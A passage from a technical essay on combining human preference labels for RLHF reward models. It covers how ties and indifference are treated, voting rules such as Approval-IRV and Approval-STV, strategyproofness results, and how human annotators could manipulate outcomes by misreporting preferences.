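The method can estimate how much hidden context a dataset contains. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate the share of the variation in reward that comes from differences between responses. With the normal version, this share was 0.89 for helpfulness data, 0.77 for harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined, where the reward model couldn't see which standard an annotator had used.

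In the Pell Grant example, the normal version still gives B the higher mean, because a normal distribution is symmetric and the majority's choice therefore always has the higher mean. An 80–20 vote for B requires $\mu_B - \mu_A$ to be 0.84 times the square root in the formula. A developer could instead score each response by the low end of its reward range. This would favour A if the model had learned that B's reward varies much more, because some people lose a great deal when the grant is missing. But the vote between A and B does not show which reward varies more, so the model would have to infer it from comparisons with other responses.

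The method still can't tell indifference from division if developers convert ties to half credit, but the version with levels needs only a small change to use ties directly. Its loss gives half credit when two rewards fall on the same level, but developers could use that event to predict a tie:

$$P(\text{tie}) = \sum_i p_i(A)\,p_i(B)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of level $i$. If everyone reports a tie, the best fit puts both responses on a single level. If people split evenly and nobody reports a tie, the model can fit this by putting B on a middle level and splitting A's probability between a higher and a lower one.

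But this formula treats the two responses' rewards as independent, which fails when the responses are similar and divisive. Suppose half the annotators love both responses and half hate both, so everyone reports a tie. If each reward were independently high or low with equal probability, the two would match only half the time. To fit the unanimous ties, training would push both responses to a single reward level, hiding the division among annotators.

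### Tests on human disagreement

*Diverging Preferences* treats the rewards of the two responses being compared as correlated, and more strongly so when more annotators report a tie. Its model predicts a tie when the rewards differ by up to 0.5, a slight preference when they differ by up to 1.5, and a strong preference beyond that. The researchers tested it on HelpSteer2 and on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators who can report ties.

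One test was whether a model could find pairs on which annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions. The score is the chance that the model rates such a pair as more divisive than a pair on which annotators agree, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Normal version, ties ignored | 0.549 | 0.573 |
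| Normal version, ties and strength used | 0.615 | 0.582 |

The new model's gain over the version that ignores ties was larger on MultiPref, which has a tie option. That gain can't all be credited to ties, because the new model also learned from the strength of preferences. Its score of 0.615 is still low, so developers could not rely on it to find most disputes.

Ordinary reward models and AI judges were about as decisive on divisive pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed on a preference. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner for 74% of divisive pairs, 73% of pairs with an agreed preference and 43% of agreed ties. A developer who replaces human annotators with such a judge would therefore lose most evidence that annotators were divided, but keep some evidence that they were indifferent.

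### A minority that may not exist

Forced choice can also suggest a minority where there is none. If 100 annotators vote 80–20 for B, 20 of them may prefer A, or 60 may prefer B while the other 40 have no preference and pick at random. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced-choice labels reveal only the margin. If $m$ is the margin as a share of annotators, the indifferent share could be anywhere from zero to $1 - |m|$, which is 40% in this example.

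A tie button shows what share of annotators are indifferent, but not whether the remaining disagreement is lasting, since people with weak or unclear preferences may answer differently on another day. Developers can check by asking the same annotators again. If the disagreement among 100 annotators comes from 20 who firmly prefer A, nobody changes their answer. If it comes from 40 who are picking at random, about 20 will. Developers can then subtract how often annotators disagree with their own earlier answers from how often two different annotators disagree. The difference is larger when more of the disagreement is lasting.

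Saravanan and colleagues prove that developers need both kinds of data to separate indifference, lasting division and noise. They tested this only on artificial data. Real annotators may remember their first answer, or always resolve indifference the same way, such as by picking the longer response. Repeated questions would then make a habit look like a preference, which is another reason to offer a tie button too.

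### What majority labels discard

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested several ways of combining real people's judgments. They had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate chatbot responses to gender-related prompts on five-point scales. They then used the toxicity ratings to train seven language models with DPO and measured how much less toxic the models became.

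| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority label | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating also gives the model more training examples, but averaging did nearly as well even though it leaves only one label per response, as a majority vote does. This is probably because averages preserve some information about how strongly people feel. If one person strongly agrees that a response is toxic (5) and two are neutral (3), the majority label is neutral. The average is 3.67, which rounds to 4 ("agree"), so the one strong view still affects the label.

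Ali and colleagues also came close to testing the effect of dropping ties. They trained models on a three-point scale of "disagree", "neutral" and "agree", and again after removing the neutral ratings. The reduction in toxicity was 0.225 with the neutral ratings and 0.198 without them, a difference that was only marginally significant. Removing ratings also shrinks the dataset, and a neutral rating of one response is not quite the same as a tie between two.

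The study doesn't show whether people in the minority were better served, because GPT-4o-mini scored every model's toxicity by a single standard. The raters disagreed about toxicity. Men, for example, rated the same responses as 18% less toxic than women did.

Keeping individual labels during training is not enough to preserve minority views if the last step averages across annotators. Muhumuza and colleagues trained one classifier on majority labels, one on the share of annotators who chose each label, and one with a separate output for each of 106 annotators. All three were right on 80–83% of posts where annotators agreed. On disputed posts, the first two were right 58% of the time and the third 55%. The third classifier averaged its 106 outputs before answering, which can erase what it had learned about minority views. Low accuracy on disputed posts is partly unavoidable, because no single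 label matches everyone's judgment.

### Separate rewards

Developers could train several reward models instead of one common one. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* with 60 simulated raters, divided equally into groups that favoured short, detailed and technical answers. A single reward model matched the raters' choices 46.9% of the time. When the researchers sorted the comparisons into three clusters and trained a reward model on each, the match rate rose to 67.9%. The difference between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

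The paper describes the problem as a majority dominating minorities, but its three groups were the same size. The experiment instead shows that one simple reward model can't satisfy three groups with conflicting tastes. It is weak evidence about real minorities because the raters were simulated, there were no ties, and the starting accuracy was below chance.

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that an average reward may suit nobody, and that someone with unusual tastes in formality, detail and level gets a poor fit on all three. Gârbacea adds that personalisation can help such users without making the model worse for others, and cites gains of 15–30% over models without personalisation on the LaMP benchmark.

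The risks of personalisation include filter bubbles, psychological manipulation and locking people into their present values. Gârbacea proposes *bounded personalisation*, in which models adapt to each user within safety limits that are the same for everyone. People must still choose those limits collectively, so the voting problem remains, but for a smaller set of questions. The model also has to learn what each user needs. A low-income student who has never heard of the Pell Grant won't ask for it, and the model may not know the student's income.

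Ties can show where personalisation is unnecessary. If 80 annotators don't mind whether a reply mentions the grant and the other 20 need it to, one reward that favours mentioning it serves nearly everyone. Separate rewards matter more when the two groups have strong, opposing preferences.

### Instant runoff with tied ranks

For decisions that must be the same for everyone, developers could use a voting rule designed for tied rankings, such as instant runoff voting. When an option is eliminated, its votes transfer to those voters' next choices. If a voter ties two options for first place, the rule can give each option a full vote or half a vote.

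Delemazure and Peters (2024), in *Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences*, call these versions Approval-IRV and Split-IRV. The following example shows how they can differ:

| Annotators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40 | A and B tied, then C |
| 25 | B, A, C |
| 35 | C, A, B |

With split votes, A starts with 20, B with 45 and C with 35. A is eliminated, and B beats C by 65 to 35. With full votes, A starts with 40, B with 65 and C with 35. C is eliminated, and its 35 supporters move to A, which beats B by 75 to 65.

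A seems the better choice. More annotators prefer it to B than the reverse (35 to 25), and it beats C by 65 to 35, so it is the Condorcet winner. Splitting tied votes eliminates A because the 40 annotators who like A and B equally each give it only half a vote.

Some voting rules score each option by its positions in the rankings and repeatedly eliminate the option with the lowest score. Delemazure and Peters prove that, with at least four options, Approval-IRV is the only such rule with two desirable properties.

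*Independence of clones* means that adding an option everyone ranks next to an existing one, or level with it, doesn't change which kind of option wins. Split-IRV violates this property. In one example, c wins when a near-copy of it is also an option. Without the copy, the scores are 4.5 for a, 4 for b and 6.5 for c, so Split-IRV eliminates b, and a then beats c.

The other property is *respect for cohesive majorities*. If more than half of voters put the same option in their top rank, even tied with others, the winner must be a top choice of at least one of those voters. To prove this for Approval-IRV, suppose the rule is about to eliminate the shared option. That option still has approval from more than half of voters, and it has the lowest score, so each remaining option also has approval from more than half. Any two majorities overlap, so each remaining option is a top choice of someone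 in the original majority.

Delemazure and Peters deliberately do not require an option to win just because a majority puts it in its top rank. In their example, option a has such a majority, but 49% of voters strictly prefer b to a and only 4% strictly prefer a to b. Approval-IRV elects b, while Split-IRV elects a.

Approval-IRV is also the only rule of its type that matches ordinary instant runoff on strict rankings and satisfies *indifference monotonicity*, which means that a winning option still wins if a voter raises it to tie with the options just above it. Under Split-IRV, this change can make the option lose, because the tie also takes support away from the options it joins and can change which option is eliminated next.

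### What pairwise labels leave out

A reward model trained with half credit can't respect cohesive majorities. Delemazure and Peters prove that no rule based only on margins can, and half-credit rankings depend only on margins. Seven annotators are enough to show this:

| Annotators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | A and B tied, then C |
| 2 | A, then B and C tied |
| 3 | C, B, A |

A beats C by 4 to 3, C beats B by 3 to 2, and B beats A by 3 to 2. Each response wins once and loses once, both by one vote, so half credit for ties gives all three the same reward. But four of the seven annotators put A in their top rank, and none of those four put C there. Approval-IRV eliminates B and then elects A.

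To use such a rule, developers would need people to rank several responses to the same prompt, or at least mark the ones they find acceptable. They would also need to accept ties. In many US elections, a ballot stops counting once the count reaches a tied rank. Delemazure and Peters found 899 ballots with usable ties among 206,117 in San Francisco's 2019 mayoral election. These ballots were more common in lower-income precincts, so discarding them removed slightly more votes there.

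### Near-copies in the training data

Preference data is likely to contain near-copies of responses because language models write the responses and often produce similar ones. Procaccia and colleagues prove that in standard reward training, adding a near-copy can change the rewards substantially, however similar it is to the original. To fix this, they weight each response by how much of the space of possible responses is closer to it than to any other response in the data, then multiply the loss for each comparison by the weights of both responses. A response and its near-copy share roughly the weight that the original had alone, so the copy adds little influence.

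The resulting ranking is a weighted Borda count. In the earlier example, two paraphrases of B moved A from second place to first. If the three versions of B share the weight that B had alone, B goes back to first place.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris, using GPT-4o-mini to write the descriptions and to simulate annotators who cared about food, art or romance. Adding near-copies changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art under standard training, but hardly changed the scores when the weights were used. They note that the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

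The method could harm some minorities, because it assumes that everyone values similar texts similarly. Two replies that differ only in the name they use for a community would look like near-copies, so each would get a small weight. The comparison between them would have little effect on training, even though nine annotators may care about the name. Developers couldn't detect the problem from the tie rate, since 90 of 100 people might report a tie. They would need to check whether anyone consistently prefers one reply before treating the two as copies.

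### Several responses or a random one

A single response can't represent opposed groups in proportion to their size. If 80 people want B and 20 want A, either choice satisfies only one group. A compromise response may exist, but no voting rule can guarantee one.

Selecting several responses instead of one makes proportional representation possible. Approval-STV, Delemazure and Peters' extension of the single transferable vote, gives each of $n$ voters a weight of 1. To choose $k$ options, it selects an option when the voters who currently have it in their top rank hold more than $n/(k+1)$ of remaining weight in total, then deducts $n/(k+1)$ from that total. If no option qualifies, the rule eliminates one and voters move on to their next choices.

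Suppose developers want two responses chosen by 100 annotators with one vote each, so selecting a response uses 33.3 votes. Sixty annotators tie A and B for first place, and 40 prefer C and are indifferent between A and B. Selecting A leaves the 60 with 26.7 votes, which isn't enough for B. The 40 have enough votes for C, so the result is A and C. Picking the two responses with the highest half-credit rewards would instead give A and B, which every annotator considers equally good.

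Delemazure and Peters prove that Approval-STV gives every large enough group its share of the chosen options. If more than $\ell n/(k+1)$ of the $n$ voters all rank some set of at least $\ell$ options at least as high as everything else, then at least $\ell$ of the $k$ chosen options will be from that set or be ones that some member of the group ranks at least as high as an option in the set. Splitting tied votes doesn't guarantee this.

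The formula also shows that when developers choose only one response ($k = 1$), a group needs more than half of the voters to have a guarantee, so no minority has one. A group of 20 in 100 has a guarantee only if developers choose at least five responses, and a group of nine only if they choose at least eleven. But if the other 91 voters are indifferent, the nine don't need a guarantee, because their preference can decide even a single choice without overriding anyone.

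The responses could be drafts for the user to choose from, or positions presented side by side in a single reply. Chua and colleagues warn that even methods designed for diverse preferences can fail if they reduce several acceptable answers to one target. The acceptability judgments they collected in Malaysia would suit Approval-STV well, since participants could accept every response they found good enough. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes training a separate policy for each type of annotator as a similar move from electing one winner to several.

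A policy can also represent groups by choosing responses at random. With two responses, maximal lotteries always choose the majority's favourite, but Bradley–Terry training can produce both if the penalty that holds the policy near its starting point is strong enough. If the starting policy produces A and B equally often, the trained policy's odds of producing B over A are B's ratio of wins to losses raised to the power $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the penalty weight. With $\beta = 1$, an 80–20 vote for B leads the policy to produce B 80% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are about a million to one. The reward is the same in both cases, so a minority's preference can disappear during policy training even if the reward model has recorded its share accurately.

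An answer's proportional share depends on how developers treat ties. With nine votes for A, one for B and 90 ties, a model at $\beta = 1$ produces A 54% of the time if each tie counts as half a vote for each answer, and 90% of the time if developers drop the ties. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) aims to match a model's answers to data on how people's values are distributed for each question, rather than inferring shares from pairwise labels.

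Expressing a minority value in only a share of conversations may do little for an individual user. If the assistant mentions the Pell Grant in 20% of conversations, chosen at random, most low-income students who ask once won't hear about it. Mentioning it briefly in every reply would reach all of them and leave each of the other users at most 0.1 units worse off.

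## How annotators can gain by misreporting indifference

Every calculation so far has assumed that annotators report what they think. Suppose 11 annotators compare three responses, and a tie counts as half a vote for each side:

| Annotators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 7 | B, A, C |
| 4 | A, then B and C tied |

Suppose 7 annotators prefer response B to A and A to C, while 4 prefer A to the other two and are indifferent between B and C. If a tie counts as half a vote for each response, B gets 7 votes against A and 9 against C, for a Borda count of 16. A gets 4 and 11, for a total of 15, and C gets 2. Standard reward training ranks responses by Borda count, so B gets the highest reward. If the 4 annotators who favor A claim to prefer C to B, B's count falls to 14 and A wins with 15. They don't risk a worse outcome by misreporting, because they are indifferent between B and C, and C's count rises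 only to 4.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda voting can give annotators this kind of incentive. A single liar also gains, because rewards change gradually. The four lies together move A's reward from 0.16 below B's to 0.14 above it, and each contributes roughly a quarter of the change. With $\beta = 0.1$, the four lies would raise a fully optimised policy's odds of A over B from a fifth of their starting value to about four times their starting value.

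Dropping ties doesn't help. If the four annotators are honest, B finishes ahead of A, but if they lie, there are no ties to drop and A wins as before. Removing the tie button makes things worse, because the four must then pick between B and C and can choose C every time without lying.

A rule that always elects the Condorcet winner would resist this particular lie, since after it B beats both A and C by 7 to 4. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* recommends such rules and richer labels, such as three-way ones, as defences against manipulation. The example shows that a third label doesn't remove the incentive to lie by itself.

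### Mild preferences and false ties

A simpler incentive to misreport arises with only two responses. In the earlier example, 80 annotators had a negligible preference for B and 20 had a strong preference for A. The 80 reported ties, so A won by 60 to 40. Each of the 80 could help B by reporting their slight preference instead. If 21 of them do, B wins by 50.5 to 49.5.

Those 21 still report truthfully which response they prefer, but they no longer report a small preference as a tie, and those ties had protected the minority. Annotators who follow an instruction to report a tie when the difference is negligible therefore give up influence voluntarily. Graded scales have the same weakness. When a pipeline trains only on the stronger grades, as Meta's did for Llama 3, an annotator who wants to affect the model has reason never to call a response "marginally better".

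Annotators can also report a tie when they have a preference. Someone who ranks A, B and C in that order helps B, A's rival, by honestly choosing B over C. Calling B and C tied takes half a point from B, and claiming to prefer C takes a full point. The false tie lowers B's score less, but it is less likely to make C win by accident, and it looks exactly like honest indifference.

### One strategic annotator

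A rule is *strategyproof* if no participant can gain by misreporting preferences, whatever the others report. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied whether RLHF can be strategyproof. In their model, each of $k$ annotators values responses by a weighted sum of known features, labels $n$ comparisons and cares about the final policy. The developer wants the policy with the highest average value across annotators.

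One existing method estimates each annotator's weights separately and adds up the resulting rewards. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a single annotator can ruin it by overstating a feature that nobody cares about. In a version of their construction with simpler numbers, the method allows weights of up to 10. Ten annotators give accuracy a weight of 1 and ignore everything else, while an eleventh gives a weight of 1 to mentions of a favourite brand.

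| Response | Accuracy | Brand mentions | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.9 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.1 | 10 |

With honest reports, A has a total value of 99 and B has 0.1. If the eleventh annotator instead labels as though length had a weight of 10 and nothing else mattered, B's apparent total becomes 100 and the method picks B. The annotator gains 0.1 units, and the true total falls from 99 to 0.1.

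Standard training pools everyone's labels, which limits each annotator to one vote per comparison. How much this limit reduces manipulation depends on how ties are treated. Suppose ten honest annotators report a tie between two responses that differ only in length, and an eleventh picks the longer one. Counting each tie as half a vote for each response gives a 6–5 vote and a reward gap of $\log(6/5)$, about 0.18. Dropping the ties leaves one unopposed vote, so the gap grows without limit. A manipulator therefore has the most power over features to which everyone else is indifferent, and dropping ties removes the only labels that counteract the manipulator's vote.

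### What strategyproofness costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method, meaning one that protects against lying, achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible total value. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. Under that theorem, if at least three options can win, the only strategyproof rules that pick a single winner are dictatorships, in which one fixed voter always decides.

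A dictatorship can choose a response with far less total value than another. Suppose there are 100 annotators, and the dictator's favourite response is worth 1 to the dictator and almost nothing to anyone else. Another response is worth 0.99 to the dictator and 1 to each of the others. The dictator's choice has a total value of about 1, while the other response has a total value of nearly 100.

Drawing the dictator at random doesn't solve this. Suppose each of 100 annotators has a different favourite, worth 1 to that annotator and almost nothing to the others, and they all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. Any dictator would choose their own favourite, for a total value of about 1, while the shared second choice would give 99.

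These are worst cases over every possible set of preferences, so a method can do better if preferences have a helpful structure. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose one called the *pessimistic median*:

1. Estimate each annotator's weights from that person's own labels, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median weight across annotators.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians that the margins of error allow.

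In the example with eleven annotators, the median weight is 1 for accuracy and 0 for brand mentions and length, so the method picks A whatever the eleventh annotator reports. An annotator whose weight is above the median can't raise the median by claiming a higher weight, and claiming a lower one can only move the median further from the annotator's true weight.

With finite data the method is only approximately strategyproof, and it needs strong assumptions. Every annotator's reward must be a weighted sum of the same known features. The policy must be able to adjust each feature's average level independently of the others. This assumption fails for length and detail, because no policy can give very detailed answers in very few words. Each annotator's comparisons must also cover every direction in which the policy could change. Even then, the bound on what an annotator can gain by lying shrinks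 only in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons per annotator. A language model has thousands of internal features, so using them could require many thousands of comparisons from every annotator.

The paper also argues that the chosen policy approaches the best one as annotators and comparisons increase, but the proof assumes that the median weight approaches the average weight, which is false when preferences are skewed. In the Pell Grant example, 80 annotators would give a mention of the grant a weight of −0.1 and 20 would give it a weight of 5. The average is 0.92 but the median is −0.1, so the method would leave the grant out however many annotators the developers recruited.

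Indifference makes this more extreme. If 90 of 100 annotators give no weight to whether a response uses a community's correct name, the median weight is zero and the other ten have no influence. Taking the median removes the influence of an honest minority just as it removes a manipulator's, because both place weight on something that most people ignore.

### When honesty is the best strategy

Under different assumptions, ordinary RLHF is strategyproof. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) again treats each annotator's values as a weighted sum of features, and assumes that annotators always choose the response they prefer. The trained model then chooses between responses in pairs like those in the training data, using the Bradley–Terry probabilities of its learned reward.

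They prove that, on average, each annotator does exactly as well under this model as under a lottery that draws an annotator at random for each pair and follows that person's choice. An annotator gains nothing by lying to such a lottery, because their answer matters only if they are drawn, and then the honest answer is best.

This seems to conflict with the opening example, in which a lie helped the four annotators who wanted A, but the two results differ in how the model uses its reward. If it chooses between random pairs, the four lies raise A's chance against B from 46.1% to 53.5% and lower its chance against C from 90.3% to 82.9%. These changes cancel exactly because training matches A's total predicted wins to its actual total of 15, which a false report about B and C doesn't change. The lie helps them only if the policy concentrates on the highest-reward response, as it does when $\beta$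 is small. Developers usually want some of that concentration, so the theorem gives limited reassurance about RLHF in practice.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also exclude ties by assuming that no annotator is indifferent on any pair the model will face. In a footnote, they suggest breaking ties arbitrarily, since the result doesn't affect an indifferent annotator. But it can matter a great deal to the other annotators. If the 90 indifferent annotators in the running example shared a small bias toward B, B would come out ahead. The rule would still be strategyproof, because none of the 90 has a reason to choose differently.

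Near-ties cause a further problem because real annotators make errors. Someone who slightly prefers A might choose it only 55% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a person always gains by acting as though the preference were stronger, and that exaggerating more always helps more. The difference between the noisy and error-free cases shrinks exponentially as annotators become more decisive. However, the bound on this difference depends on each annotator's weakest preference, so a single near-tie can make it almost uninformative for that person.

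Drawing annotators at random can also cause a large loss. The paper proves that the loss has no limit in the worst case, when a small group has a strong preference and a large majority has a weak preference the other way. The loss was moderate in four real datasets, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, because none of them had that pattern.

### Lotteries over tied rankings

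With more than two responses, *random dictatorship* picks an annotator at random and chooses that person's favourite. Brandl (2015) explains in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* that, for strict rankings, it is the only rule that is strategyproof and efficient and treats annotators equally. A lottery is *efficient* if no other lottery is better for someone and worse for nobody.

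Random dictatorship doesn't specify what to do if the chosen annotator has several favourites. Flipping a coin between them is wasteful. If nine annotators prefer A to B and 91 are indifferent, breaking ties with a coin flip selects A only 54.5% of the time, even though always choosing A would benefit the nine and harm nobody.

*Random serial dictatorship* avoids this waste by consulting more annotators. It puts them in a random order, and each in turn keeps only their favourites among the remaining options. If nine annotators prefer A and the other 91 are indifferent, A now wins every time.

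This solution keeps all the properties with up to three options, but not with more. In *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving*, Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2016) prove that with at least four annotators and four options, no rule for rankings that allow ties can be efficient and strategyproof while treating all annotators alike and all options alike. This holds even under a weak definition of strategyproofness, where a lie counts as a violation only if it helps the annotator for every set of values that fits their ranking. A computer search found a contradiction among 47 sets of rankings, and a proof-checking program verified the proof.

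One of their examples has four annotators:

| Annotator | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A and C tied, then B and D tied |
| 2 | B and D tied, then A and C tied |
| 3 | A and D tied, then B, then C |
| 4 | B and C tied, then A, then D |

The four annotators can be ordered in 24 ways. If the order is 1, 2, 3, 4, annotator 1 keeps A and C, annotator 2 is indifferent between them, and annotator 3 picks A. Across all 24 orders, A and B win seven times each, and C and D win five times each.

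A coin flip between A and B is better than serial dictatorship. Both give every annotator a 50% chance of getting one of their favourites. But serial dictatorship also gives annotator 3 a 5/24 chance of C, that annotator's worst option, and annotator 4 the same chance of D. The coin flip never selects C or D, and it leaves annotators 1 and 2 as well off as under serial dictatorship.

Random serial dictatorship therefore remains strategyproof but loses efficiency. The loss comes only from the probabilities it assigns to the options, because no option here is better than another for someone and worse for nobody. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) notes that random serial dictatorship satisfies every condition if efficiency only requires never selecting an option that is dominated in this way.

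Maximal lotteries keep efficiency and lose strategyproofness. In the four-person example, A beats D by one vote, B beats C by one vote, and all other pairs are level, so the coin flip between A and B is a maximal lottery. Five annotators are enough to show how someone can manipulate the method:

| Annotators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 1 | C, A, B |
| 2 | A, then B and C tied |

A beats B by 3 to 2, B beats C by 2 to 1, and C beats A by 3 to 2. All margins are 1, so the lottery gives each response a probability of one-third. The annotators who want A are indifferent between B and C. If one of them falsely reports preferring B to C, B's margin over C rises to 2. As in the earlier cycle, a bigger win for B over C helps A, whose probability rises to 50%. That annotator benefits however much they value A, because they don't care how B and C split the rest.

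Even if developers accepted the inefficiency of random serial dictatorship, they couldn't easily switch to it. It requires each annotator's full ranking of the same responses, which preference datasets rarely contain.

### Skipping a comparison

Annotators can also influence the result by skipping comparisons. If a tie counts as half a win for each response, reporting one shrinks the reward gap between the two responses, while skipping the comparison leaves the gap unchanged. If developers drop ties, skipping and reporting a tie have the same effect.

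Annotators can help a favourite without saying anything false by skipping some comparisons. Someone who ranks A above B and B above C can answer the comparisons that involve A and skip the one between B and C, where an honest answer would help B against A.

Withholding an answer has a much greater effect in some interfaces. In HelpSteer3, one press of the "Neither response is valid" button deletes the pair, so an annotator who expects to be outvoted four to one could use it as a veto.

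### The no-show paradox

Under some voting rules, people can get a result they prefer by not voting rather than voting honestly, which theorists call the *no-show paradox*. Suppose annotators have voted on four responses. C beats A by 10 votes, B beats D by 10, D beats C by 6 and A beats B by 4, with the other two pairs level. Under Minimax, B wins, because its only loss is by 4 votes and every other response loses to some rival by more than that.

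Two more annotators join, and both rank the responses A, B, C, D. Their votes widen B's loss to A from 4 to 6 and narrow C's loss to D from 6 to 4. C's worst loss is now the smallest of the four, so C wins. Both newcomers prefer B to C and would have been better off not voting.

Requiring the newcomers to answer every question wouldn't prevent this if the interface had a tie button. A ballot of only ties changes no margins, so they could keep B as the winner by reporting that all four responses were equal.

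Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with at least four options and 25 voters, every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner has the no-show paradox, meaning a voter can sometimes gain by not voting. In *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016) used a program that solves logic problems to find the exact threshold of 12 voters. They also found thresholds for more specific rules and for rules that select a set of winners or a lottery.

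| Type of rule | Can avoid the paradox with four options | Cannot avoid it with four or more options |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | Up to 3 voters | From 4 |
| Minimax | Up to 6 | From 7 |
| Any Condorcet rule, one winner | Up to 11 | From 12 |
| Any Condorcet rule, lottery | Up to 11 | From 12 |
| Any Condorcet rule, set of winners, pessimistic voters | Up to 13 | From 14 |
| Any Condorcet rule, set of winners, optimistic voters | Up to 16 | From 17 |

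Pessimistic voters judge a set by its worst member and optimistic voters by its best. The lottery result requires that voting never lowers a voter's expected value, whatever values they assign to the options, as long as those values fit their ranking. Brandt and colleagues note that rules can meet weaker versions of this requirement and still elect Condorcet winners.

The rule that works for up to 11 voters is a table that lists a winner for each of more than 1.2 million voting patterns. In 99.8% of the patterns, the listed winner is a Minimax winner. A panel of three to five annotators, as in HelpSteer3, is small enough to use such a rule, but a panel of a hundred is far too large.

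These thresholds assume strict rankings, and ties make the problem worse. *Condorcet's principle and the strong no-show paradoxes* shows that every Condorcet rule produces two more serious failures when there are at least four candidates and voters can express indifference. A ballot that ranks a candidate first can make that candidate lose to one ranked lower, and a ballot that ranks a candidate last can make that candidate win.

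Under minimax, a tie can cause the first of these failures. A ballot that puts B alone in first place reduces each of B's losses by one vote, and no rival's worst loss can shrink by more than that. But a ballot that ties B with A leaves B's loss to A unchanged. Suppose three annotators arrive instead of the two newcomers, and each ties A and B for first place, followed by C and then D. B's worst loss stays at 4 votes and C's falls to 3, so C wins, although all three put B in their top rank.

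Borda counts avoid the no-show paradox. With half credit for ties, a full honest ballot never gives a response fewer points than one ranked below it, so adding one can't replace the winner with something the annotator likes less. Developers who instead adopt a Condorcet rule to resist lies like the one in the opening example accept that some annotators may do better by not taking part. The Borda guarantee applies only to annotators who compare every pair. Someone who prefers A can still harm A by comparing only B and C.

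### Two responses

Strategyproofness is much easier to achieve with only two responses. Under majority rule, a vote for A can only help A, so nobody gains by voting against their preference. The same is true if ties are dropped or give each response half credit, because both methods follow the majority when there are only two responses.

*Sequential unanimity voting rules for binary social choice* (Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou, 2024) describes a family of strategyproof alternatives to majority rule. These rules treat the two options alike but can give some voters more power. In the paper's example, seven professors choose between two job candidates. The department first asks the two full professors, and if they agree, their choice wins. If not, it asks the two associate professors and then two of the assistant professors, stopping as soon as a pair agrees. If no pair agrees, the last assistant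 professor decides. A developer could similarly consult experts first and ask other annotators only when the experts disagree.

For strict preferences, this family contains every strategyproof rule that treats the two options alike. Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou extend the rules to indifferent voters but know of no complete description of the strategyproof rules in that case. Such a description is harder to find because an indifferent voter never gains by lying, so strategyproofness does little to restrict how a rule can respond to that voter's report.

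The two-response guarantee is also weaker in reward training than in an election, because a label on one pair affects other pairs. An annotator may accept a worse result on one pair to get a better result on another. Annotators may also care about the size of the reward gap. Someone who prefers A but wants the model to present both views might vote for B to keep A's lead small.

### Motive and information

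These results prove that annotators can gain by lying, but they don't measure how often annotators lie. Most paid annotators probably have little motive, since each is usually one of many and the finished model's behaviour may hardly affect them. People without opinions have even less reason to lie. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should establish whether labels express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. In routine annotation, careless labels are probably a larger problem than strategic ones.

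Paid annotators also lack the information they would need to tell the more elaborate lies. To help A by ranking C above B, an annotator must know that B is A's closest rival, that C can't win and that the pipeline will use the B–C comparison to set B's reward. An annotator who sees two unlabelled responses at a time knows none of this. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes annotators as strategic "once they understand the aggregation rule", but companies publish little about how they treat ties.

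Exaggerating a preference requires no such knowledge. An annotator with strong political views can always choose the answer that fits those views and never report a tie. If a pair has only one label, no other annotator's vote offsets the exaggeration.

The motive is stronger for people with a stake in the result, such as a company's employees voting on a public comparison site or campaigners who join an annotation project. It may also be stronger for community representatives invited by developers to help decide how a model should behave. They are more likely to know how the developers count votes and may feel entitled to use that knowledge. Developers who take minority values most seriously could therefore be among the most exposed to manipulation.

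*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes payment schemes that developers could use to encourage truthful answers even when nobody can check them, although Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many applications. A badly designed scheme could give annotators a new reason to lie. Suppose annotators earn a bonus for matching a randomly chosen colleague, and the votes are nine for A, one for B and 90 ties. Someone who prefers A has an 8 in 99 chance of a match by saying so and a 90 in 99 chance by reporting a tie, so all nine would have a financial reason to hide their preference. A more careful scheme called Bayesian truth serum rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, so a minority answer can still earn money.

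Hiring standards can have a similar effect without any bonus. When OpenAI hired annotators for InstructGPT, it favoured those who agreed with its researchers. An applicant who knew this had a reason to guess the researchers' answers, and to report a tie wherever the researchers seemed unlikely to see a difference.
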